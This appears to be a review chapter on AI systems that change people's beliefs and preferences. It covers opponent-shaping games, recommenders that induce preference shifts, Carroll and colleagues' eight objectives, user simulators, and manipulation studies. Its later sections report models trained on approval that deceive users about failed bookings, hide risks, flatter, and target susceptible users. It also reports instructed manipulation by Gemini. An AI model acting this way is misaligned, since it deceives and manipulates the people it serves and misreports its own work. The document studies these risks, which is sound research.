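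People do not learn by following gradients, but an agent can apparently be exploited without learning that way. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a model against many different opponents until it could work out how to respond to a new one within a single game. After they froze its parameters, it could still adapt to what it observed, much as a person might, and a second model learned to extort it by exploiting this adaptation.

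A shaper would also need to predict how a person will adapt. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) replace LOLA's derivative through the other agent's parameters with one through its beliefs, assuming that observers update by a form of Bayes' rule. A designer can't read a person's parameters but could build an approximate model of how the person's beliefs change.

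Several differences from these experiments could protect people. People can consult others, walk away, or reject a deal they consider unfair. The games also last for hundreds of rounds and have fixed rewards that are easy to measure. With DUOS, the shift to one-sided cooperation happened over 1,000 rounds against an opponent that did not check why its rewards were falling.

All the scores above come from programs playing other programs, so they don't show whether a learning shaper could extort a real person or teach people to cooperate. The closest human evidence in this game comes from people playing programs with fixed strategies. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) found that extortionate programs outscored every person they played. They still earned less than generous programs did, because people refused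 to cooperate fully even though this reduced their own rewards. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) found that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were dealing with a computer, as users of an AI system generally do.

Neither experiment shows what would happen with a program that learns. Refusing to cooperate punishes a program with a fixed strategy but cannot change how it plays. Lu and colleagues point out that an agent could in principle overcome extortion by recognizing that its opponent can change and punishing the opponent until it does. People who hold out against a learning shaper might therefore get better terms, or the shaper might learn how much unfairness they will accept.

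## Assistants that change what a person wants

In an assistance game, the person's reward parameter θ never changes, and most of the shaping experiments also fixed each player's payoffs. Steering could change what people did or believed, but not what was good for them. An AI that can change what people want can also satisfy them by giving them wants that are easier to meet.

### Recommenders that make people easier to please

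Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because more content suits them or because the people who hold them choose more predictably. A recommender system that maximizes long-term engagement therefore has an incentive to move its users towards the easier ones. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict such shifts before a recommender is deployed, and to train recommenders that avoid them.

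Their human model is a neural network that estimates a user's next preferences from the lists of items the user has seen and what the user picked from each. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume that a version of the Boltzmann formula connects preferences to choices. They train the network to estimate preferences that make the recorded choices probable. The network can then simulate a user of a recommender that nobody has deployed yet, to predict how that recommender would change people's tastes.

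To penalize bad shifts, the researchers also needed some idea of which shifts are acceptable. They used two rough standards: the preferences a user started with, and the preferences the user would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. They call the second "natural preference shifts". The penalized recommender maximizes a sum with equal weights:

value of chosen items under present preferences + value under initial preferences + value under natural preferences

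Changing someone's tastes now gains the recommender less, because two of the three terms still judge the items by tastes it did not shape.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. Preferences were directions on a circle, and every user started near 130°. The researchers made users more predictable near 80° and 270°, so that moving them there would raise a recommender's score. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and trained the human model on 7,500 of them. The table shows the scores of recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

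| Recommender | Present preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving users into one region of the circle, where their choices were worth about nothing by their original tastes. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30%, which the paper describes as slight. The penalized recommenders were also optimized for the total in the last column, so their high totals show that the penalty can be optimized but don't show that the resulting tastes were good.

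A company could not train on its users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained long-term recommenders on the learned human model. The penalized recommender had a true total of 15.52, and the unpenalized one had 3.36. Estimates from the human model put the two in the correct order, but the estimate for the unpenalized recommender was 7.17, more than twice its true total. A designer who relied on that estimate would have seen the problem but underestimated it.

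Both recommenders trained on the same human model but differed in whose preferences counted. Neither of the paper's standards settles whose preferences should count. Few people want a system that keeps their tastes from changing, and there is no special reason to defer to tastes formed by random recommendations either.

### A decision process in which values change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat this as a general problem. They give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has these parts:

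- a set of world states s and a set of AI actions a
- a set Θ of reward parameters θ, each standing for a state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a reward function R_θ for each θ
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next world state and the next state of mind

The AI's action can therefore change the person as well as the world. Each R_θ can also assign reward to what the AI does while the person is in a different state of mind, just as Alice, when she makes her first request, has a view about what should happen when she later asks for fast food. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows every R_θ and the transition rule, so the difficulties that follow do not come from ignorance about the person.

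A process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach. In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state of mind.

| Who judges | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

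Natural Bob thinks the AI should never show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob thinks the AI should always show it to him.

One way to decide is to judge each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Influencing Bob every time earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing is better over one step (10 against −100) and over two (20 against 0), but over three steps influence earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. An AI that maximizes real-time reward over three or more steps will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

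To say that an AI influenced someone, we need to know how that person would have changed without it. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of θ when the AI follows the inaction policy. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution, and an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person. This includes side effects, so an AI with an unrelated goal still has an influence incentive if all the best ways to reach that goal happen to change the person.

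The definition is only as clear as the idea of inaction. For a social media feed, inaction could mean showing posts in chronological order, showing random posts, or having no feed at all. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and argue that designers should be especially careful where it is.

### Is Bob better off?

A defender of real-time reward could say that if the numbers are right, Bob gains from the change and the AI should go ahead. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can compare the scores of a person's different selves and add them up. They give another example to show how odd the results can be.

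| Who judges | AI does nothing | AI influences |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 5 | 0 |
| Changed self | 25 | 20 |

Both selves prefer that the AI do nothing, whatever state the person is in. But the changed self gives everything higher scores, so an AI that maximizes real-time reward goes against this shared preference and influences the person at every step except the last. Over ten steps, this earns a reward of 185, compared with 50 for doing nothing.

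Another defence is that if natural Bob really objected, he would have rated the first act of influence low enough to outweigh everything that follows. But influenced Bob could then raise his scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop adjusting his scores.

### How far ahead the AI plans

Carroll and colleagues prove that the result in Bob's case extends beyond the chosen numbers. Their theorem covers processes with two states of mind and no chance events, in which one particular action in a reachable state changes the person permanently. Every optimal policy changes the person if the AI plans far enough ahead and can earn a higher average real-time reward per step after the change than it ever could without it.

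The proof relies on the fact that reaching the point of influence takes a limited number of steps and can lose only a limited amount of reward, while the gain afterwards grows with the number of steps the AI plans ahead. In Bob's case the change is reversible, but the calculation is much the same. If natural Bob rated the first act of influence at −10,000 instead of −100, an AI planning 113 steps ahead would still influence him.

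Planning less far ahead can prevent influence that takes many steps or is rewarded too late, but it can also hide the losses that influence causes later. In the clickbait example, misleading headlines increase engagement now but make readers lose trust in the recommendations. Suppose a trusting reader yields a reward of 2 when shown ordinary news and 3 when shown clickbait, while a disillusioned reader yields 1 for news and 0 for clickbait. A recommender that looks one step ahead shows a trusting reader clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait yields at most 4, while starting with news yields up to 5. A recommender that plans for both steps therefore starts with news and shows clickbait only at the final step, when losing the reader's trust can no longer reduce its total reward.

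Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The same change could reward a recommender for fostering addictive habits, which take longer to form. They also construct a case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one. Training an AI to optimize only for the present step therefore removes some incentives to influence people but leaves others.

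### Serving a person's first wishes

If judging an AI by a person's present wishes rewards it for changing them, designers could instead judge it by the person's initial wishes. The AI would then gain nothing just by changing what the person wants. With this objective, an AI that meets natural Bob leaves him alone.

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that this can still change someone for the worse. In the example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does not pursue this ambition on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it does, he becomes a poet and hates it.

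The initial Derek rates a life of poetry highly, so the AI pushes him into it and keeps him there. The poet he becomes rates each step at −10. His dislike of poetry is a side effect of giving him what he had asked for, and the AI had no reason to cause it. Replacing −10 with a lower number would not change the AI's choice, because the poet's ratings are not part of its objective. The result can therefore be arbitrarily bad by real-time reward.

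Not everyone will agree that the AI has done wrong. Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and people often admire those who make such choices. But this AI would not reconsider after watching Derek suffer, whereas a human friend who had encouraged him probably would.

An AI can also lock in a person's initial wishes. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first interacts with him, it will keep him that way, and if he returns to his natural state of mind, it will make him a conspiracy theorist again. Regularly asking Bob what he wants may not help, because if the AI has kept him in this state, he will ask to stay in it. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that optimizes for a client's initial preferences could keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

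### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The "natural shifts" objective uses the natural reward evolution to judge actions, while the "constrained" objective uses it to limit them.

| Objective | What the AI maximizes | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Reward at each step, judged by the person as they are then | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Pays the AI to create states of mind that give high scores |
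| Final reward | Reward over all steps, judged by the person at the end | People often judge best in hindsight | Permits any change that the changed person approves of |
| Initial reward | Reward over all steps, judged by the person at the start | New wishes earn the AI nothing in themselves | Locks in early wishes, or fulfils them at the person's expense |
| Natural shifts reward | Reward at each step, judged by the person as they would have been without the AI | Leaves room for ordinary growth | Gives up on growth beyond that, and can still cause harmful influence |
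| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the natural evolution unchanged | Rules out influence directly | Rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Reward at the present step, judged by the person as they are now | The AI cannot plan to change a future it ignores | Allows influence that pays immediately, and makes the AI less capable |
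| Privileged reward | Reward over all steps, judged by one chosen version of the person | Some versions may be wiser than others | Somebody has to choose the version, and the AI may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | No single total; the AI follows an efficient policy that every version likes at least as much as inaction | No version of the person should lose by the AI's existence | Often permits only inaction |

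Several of these objectives resemble current practice, under simplifying assumptions. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement come closest to real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can resemble final reward, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. Path-specific objectives, which ignore effects that pass through the person, are close to initial reward or natural shifts reward, depending on the baseline.

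The next table shows what the AI does in the three main examples when Bob starts in his natural state and readers start out trusting.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influences him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Influences him | Pushes him into poetry | News |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
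| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Depends on the version chosen | Depends on the version chosen | Depends on the version chosen |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid harm in all three examples without anyone having to choose a version, and they do it by never doing anything. (In the clickbait example, ordinary news counts as inaction.)

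The clickbait column also points to a possible problem with the penalties in the recommender study. Initial and natural preferences both belong to a reader who has not yet lost trust, and such a reader always rates clickbait highly. A recommender that used either standard alone would therefore keep recommending clickbait indefinitely. The 2022 objective also counted present preferences, which would reflect the reader's loss of trust, but its other two terms would still favour clickbait.

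### Acting only when every version agrees

ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every reachable version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward, as judged by θ throughout. Inaction always passes this test, so the rule also requires the AI to choose, from the policies that pass, one that it could not improve for any version without making it worse for another.

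The rule does sometimes allow an AI to change what a person wants. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the AI could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor as a cook would prefer cooking, and Taylor as a teacher would prefer teaching, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career. The rule does not determine which, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that methods for combining different people's votes could help to choose. The strict rule has the advantage of never comparing one version's scores with another's.

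In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. Each time the AI shows him a conspiracy theory, natural Bob's score for that step falls from 10 to −100. Influenced Bob's score rises from −100 to 100, but the rule forbids an action if even one version of Bob objects. An AI following this rule can therefore do less when a person has more versions and they disagree more.

Versions of the person that may never exist also have a veto, because Θ contains every state of mind that some policy could produce, including policies the AI would never follow. Suppose an AI could turn someone into a conspiracy theorist but has no intention of doing so. It might still be unable to recommend a reliable newspaper, because the conspiracy theorist it could have created would object.

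Unanimity doesn't guarantee a good result either. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the AI can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. This passes the test, because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. But his real-time reward falls from −1 to −5 per step, mostly because of the anxiety. Each version judges only how much Charlie drinks, not whether becoming more anxious was worth it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that people in the framework cannot directly express preferences about how their own preferences change, and they mark this outcome as hard to assess.

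ParetoUD extends an idea from the ethics of nudging. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. Influenced Bob would pass that test. Richard Pettigrew suggested requiring the person's approval both before and after the nudge, and ParetoUD applies much the same requirement to whole policies. If that requirement leaves an AI nothing useful to do, Carroll and colleagues think designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

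### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energized, she values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she thinks the AI should nudge her even when she is tired.

Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No objective that uses only the numbers can do both. Real-time reward and final reward lead the AI to influence both people, while initial reward and ParetoUD lead it to influence neither.

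Whatever makes the two cases different ought to appear in the rewards or the states, so one could object that the model must be missing something. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is incomplete, but reply that getting people to state everything morally relevant as a reward is very hard, so an AI could easily learn similar rewards for cases that call for opposite behaviour. Designers can choose a suitable objective for Bob or for Diana by hand, but a general assistant would face thousands of such cases.

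### Helping without a theory of optimal help

Despite these results, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. They point out that people have no unifying theory of how to help someone whose wishes change, but still usually help one another in ways both sides find acceptable. AI assistants may be able to do the same. Similarly, societies hold elections even though no voting system satisfies every reasonable requirement.

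This comparison is a good reply to anyone who concludes that acceptable help is impossible, but it is less reassuring about AI systems that maximize an objective. A friend who encourages Derek does not search through thousands of ways to motivate him, and can change course if the encouragement goes badly. The comparison therefore gives more support to building assistants that show similar restraint than to picking one of the eight objectives and maximizing it.

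Carroll and colleagues also consider whether their work could help someone manipulate people. They think it would not, because a developer who wants a particular kind of influence can already reward a system for achieving it. Avoiding unwanted influence is harder, and they argue it requires a model of how people change. The recommender study fits this view, since its penalty relied on predicting the shifts.

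Later work has looked for a middle ground between inaction and unrestricted influence. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) agree that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They propose that an AI should improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change the person. One limit is on the conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another is on how much the person, looking back at the end, would wish things had gone differently.

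That second limit has the same weakness as final reward. Once influenced, Bob would look back with satisfaction, so other limits would have to protect him. Kanwal and Tran also want to keep people's beliefs well grounded and limit manipulation, but their proposal is a mathematical sketch, untested on Bob's case or any other.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study lock-in across a whole population. Each simulated person has values V, and their assistant keeps an estimate M of those values. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. The assistant pulls the person towards M with strength α, while experience pulls them with strength w towards E, the values that best suit current conditions. If E moves by v at each step, and we ignore chance and the influence of other people, these rules imply that the person eventually trails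 E by a constant distance:

lag = (v / w) · (1 + α/λ)

Without an assistant, the lag is v/w. It doubles to 2v/w if the assistant's pull on the person is as strong as its learning rate (α = λ), and quadruples to 4v/w if the pull is three times as strong (α = 3λ). People in the model also use an assistant more when it matches their present values, so they may keep relying on it while they and the assistant both fall further behind. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people's values change.

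The results come from equations and simulations, not data on real users, and they assume that each situation has a best set of values. The model also covers only one kind of influence. Because M comes entirely from the person's own past values, the assistant can hold people to old values but cannot lead them to new ones, which is what the AI does with Bob.

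## Language-model assistants trained on real and simulated users

The studies of changing preferences mostly represented people with a few lines of mathematics. Developers of language-model assistants can use something closer to a real user, because a language model can also write the user's side of a conversation. A user simulator is a model that writes the user's messages while an assistant is being trained. It is a human model because it predicts what the person will write next.

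### How an assistant practises on a simulated user

Assistants usually learn from ratings of single replies, which gives them little reason to ask questions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward each reply for the whole conversation it leads to. Their training works as follows:

1. The simulator receives a goal, such as a summary of an article it wants written, and starts a conversation. The assistant cannot see the goal.
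2. The assistant writes a possible reply.
3. The simulator and the assistant continue the conversation for a few more turns. The program repeats this to sample several possible futures.
4. The program scores each complete conversation, and the average score becomes the reward for the reply.
5. Training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

In symbols, the reward for a reply m, given the conversation so far and the goal g, is

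reward(m) = E[R\*(conversation so far, m, simulated future | g)]

R\* = match with a reference answer − min(λ · length, 1) + engagement

Here λ sets the penalty for making people read and write a lot, and another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1.

Suppose a user wants an article that is either formal or playful, with equal probability. The right article adds 1 to the assistant's score, each draft subtracts 0.3 for its length, and a question about tone subtracts 0.05. If only the first response is scored, an immediate draft averages 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, because it has the right tone half the time, while a question scores −0.05. But half of the immediate drafts need a complete rewrite, which subtracts 0.15 on average. If the conversation continues until the user has the right article, drafting first averages 1 − 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.55 and asking first scores 1 − 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.65.

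Unlike the Minecraft assistant AssistanceZero, CollabLLM simulates people's responses only during training, so the finished assistant doesn't need the simulator. Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and had GPT-4o-mini play the user. The table shows one of the four versions they trained.

| Assistant | Similarity to target article | Code that passes tests | Correct maths answers | Engagement (articles) |
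|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2% | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46% |
| Original model, told to ask questions | 35.0% | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8% | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92% |

Engagement, which was part of the reward, improved by far the most. Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an assistant. They report that CollabLLM increased users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

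The user's goal is fixed, as in an assistance game, so the assistant cannot improve the match by persuading the user to want an easier article. But an assistant could raise the engagement score by keeping people talking about things they don't need.

### Why the simulator has to be realistic

A language model told to act as a user tends to be cooperative and clear, while real users are often neither. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters by training several copies of the same small assistant and changing only the simulator. One simulator was a model instructed to play a user. Another, the learned simulator, was the same model trained further to predict what real people wrote in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

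Each simulated conversation had up to five exchanges. The simulator and the two language models that scored the conversation had access to a real user's goal, but the assistant did not. In the test with real people, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the one they preferred. The researchers also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations with a checklist for judging the next reply.

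| Comparison | Wins with real users | Wins on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against original | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Trained with learned simulator, against original | 58.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained with learned simulator, against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 63.9% |

Training against the role-playing simulator made no detectable difference with real users, although it raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the learned simulator, the same assistant scored only 72.9, while an assistant trained on the learned simulator scored 82.5. Much of what the first assistant learned was apparently specific to the role-playing simulator, which was an unrealistic user.

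When Suh and colleagues varied the size of the simulators, better simulators also produced better assistants. Assistants trained with learned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the original on WildBench 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. Enlarging the role-playing simulator brought no significant gain. This is good evidence that a more accurate human model can make an assistant more useful, although the benefits were concentrated in tasks like creative writing and editing. The two kinds of training did not differ significantly on maths and coding.

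CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, yet its users were more satisfied. The two projects differed in the size of the assistant and the reward, among other things, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Both user studies relied at least partly on what people liked, so a reply in Suh and colleagues' study could have won because it flattered the participants.

### Simulators with private thoughts

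Two projects from October 2026 also model what users think but do not say. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator partly on people's reports of why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. They also trained it to show 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as changing requirements midway or refusing to answer a clarifying question.

An agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users, but 82% to 84% when leading commercial models played the users. With simulators built specifically to imitate users, its completion rate was within about 10 percentage points of its rate with real users. When tested on nine simulators they had not seen in training, agents trained with MIMESIS as the user did better on every one than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

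MIMESIS writes a private thought before each message. During training, a "coach" turns these thoughts into notes on what the user needed, and the agent learns from the notes to anticipate similar needs. After training, the agent sees only the conversation. The training could help it notice that someone is confused but too embarrassed to say so, though an agent with a different objective could use the same skill to notice that someone is close to giving in.

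Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, have their simulator respond to each reply and rate it from 1 to 5. Using these ratings as the reward, they trained assistants about as good as those trained with separate judges, using less than half the computation. The simulator learned from ratings that another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had inferred from WildChat conversations, rather than from ratings supplied by real users. On held-out conversations, the largest simulator's ratings correlated at 0.45 with Gemini's, compared with 0.42 for a model of the same size that was only instructed to act as a user.

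Simulating users makes training cheaper. But without a fixed reference answer like the one CollabLLM uses, the assistant can also succeed by making the user easier to satisfy, at least if the simulator responds to persuasion as people do.

### When training rewards approval

Three claims are common in discussions of manipulative assistants: that language models can steer people when told to, that training can produce steering nobody asked for, and that better models of users increase steering. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others.

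Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of unrequested steering in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, to get approval from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they trained it towards the replies that got especially positive feedback and away from those that got especially negative feedback.

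| Conversation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

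These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made the therapy test more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

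A chatbot can raise its approval rate by singling out susceptible users. Suppose 98% of users approve only of sound advice, and the other 2%, the susceptible users, approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns approval 98% of the time. Now suppose that 90% of susceptible users show some sign of being susceptible, such as relying heavily on the chatbot, but only 1% of the others do. By Bayes' rule, a user who shows the sign has a 65% chance of being susceptible. Encouraging everyone who shows it, and giving everyone else sound advice, raises approval to 98.8%. The gain is small and easy to miss in average ratings, but a system that maximizes approval will still encourage these users, about a third of whom wanted sound advice.

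Williams and colleagues had trouble preventing this harmful behaviour. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as 75% of the data, did little to change it but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from falsely saying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

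The experiment shows that training can produce a model that finds and exploits susceptible users if their feedback rewards this behavior. It cannot show how often real users' feedback would reward it, because the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward. They also describe the setup for risky choices as unrealistic. They cite a study with human participants from the same period, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions.

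### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind the product, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

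OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes as a whole "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said this was the first time the company had added such a reward. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

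*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline tests did not detect the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released the update after a trial in which users responded well. That trial had much the same blind spot as the training, since a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well when tested on user approval.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. The episode is the clearest real-world case in this section of training that produced influence nobody wanted. The exact cause is less clear, because the explanation comes from the company and the update combined several changes. The episode also doesn't show that GPT‑4o singled out susceptible people the way Williams and colleagues' model did.

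### Unrequested pressure on users' values

Later studies measured steering in other models. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on how well they support people's ability to shape their own lives. One of its six parts, "Avoid Value Manipulation", has 500 questions from simulated users with unusual values. For example, a user might prefer a job that pays $45,654 to a higher-paying one because the number reads the same backwards. An assistant scores well if it accepts this value and helps the user act on it, and loses points if it pushes the user towards the higher-paying job.

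The average score was 41.6%. Meta's models scored 56.2%, xAI's 50.2% and Anthropic's 23.3%, although Anthropic's did best on the benchmark as a whole. Nobody had told the models to change the user's mind, so low scores are some evidence of unrequested steering. The test does not show which part of training caused it, or whether a real person would have changed their mind.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Sturgeon and colleagues read samples of the replies and judged that the models generally accepted strange values, even though the average score was middling. Another language model assigned the scores. Across the whole benchmark, it agreed only moderately with human raters, who agreed even less with one another. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking of companies may no longer hold.

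### Steering on instruction

The evidence is much stronger for models told to steer users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided money between two invented investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side.

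The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to put more money into the riskier fund. In one condition they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it only not to deceive anyone. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus.

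Both versions of the model changed people's beliefs about policy and finance more often than the cards did. In the finance experiments, people who talked to either version were also more likely to stake their bonus. The results for health were weaker. The version with only a goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing beliefs, while the version with tactics more often got people to switch sides.

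In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was told only to change the person's mind. A model can therefore turn to manipulative tactics without being told to use them. But the researchers had still asked it to influence the person, whereas the steering that Williams and colleagues found was unrequested.

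Using more tactics often did not give the model more influence. The two versions had similar effects on most measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in the direction the model promoted, while maligning other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were correlated with more change in that direction. These correlations are exploratory, and the outcomes also count people who changed their minds because the model gave them good reasons.

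*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between tactics and effects in everyday advice. In the study, 1,035 people each had one conversation with GPT-4o on a topic such as loneliness, investing or online privacy. Some versions of the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user more dependent on it, and others had a hidden benevolent aim or no hidden aim. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

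Across all versions, ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting movement in both directions. People who talked to a model with a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. The researchers then applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation to the conversations. Of the nine scores these methods produced, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with how far people moved, and only weakly (0.14). A developer who looks only for manipulative language could therefore miss conversations that change people's minds and flag others that have little effect. Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so the study did not measure how long the changes lasted.

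### Whether better user models increase steering

This claim has the least evidence. Shen and colleagues did measure how well language models can predict changes in belief. They gave four models the full conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The best model's typical error was about 20 points, only slightly better than the error of about 22 points from assuming everyone would change by the average amount.

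Adding a detailed profile of the person, with their age, job, personality and moral values, did not help consistently. The correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42 for one model and barely changed for the other three. The conversation may already reveal most of what matters about the user, so knowledge of the user could still be useful for steering. But the models were given finished conversations, and predicting which reply will change someone's mind is probably harder.

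Shen and colleagues suggest using such predictions to check how much an assistant influences people. A developer could run the predictor on simulated conversations and remove replies that are likely to mislead users. Someone else could use the same predictions as a reward to train an assistant to change people's beliefs as much as possible.

Research on personalized persuasion gives mixed results. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. They also cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which personalization had only small effects and the amount of factual information mattered more. Williams and colleagues' model did use information about people to select whom to encourage, but those people were simulated.

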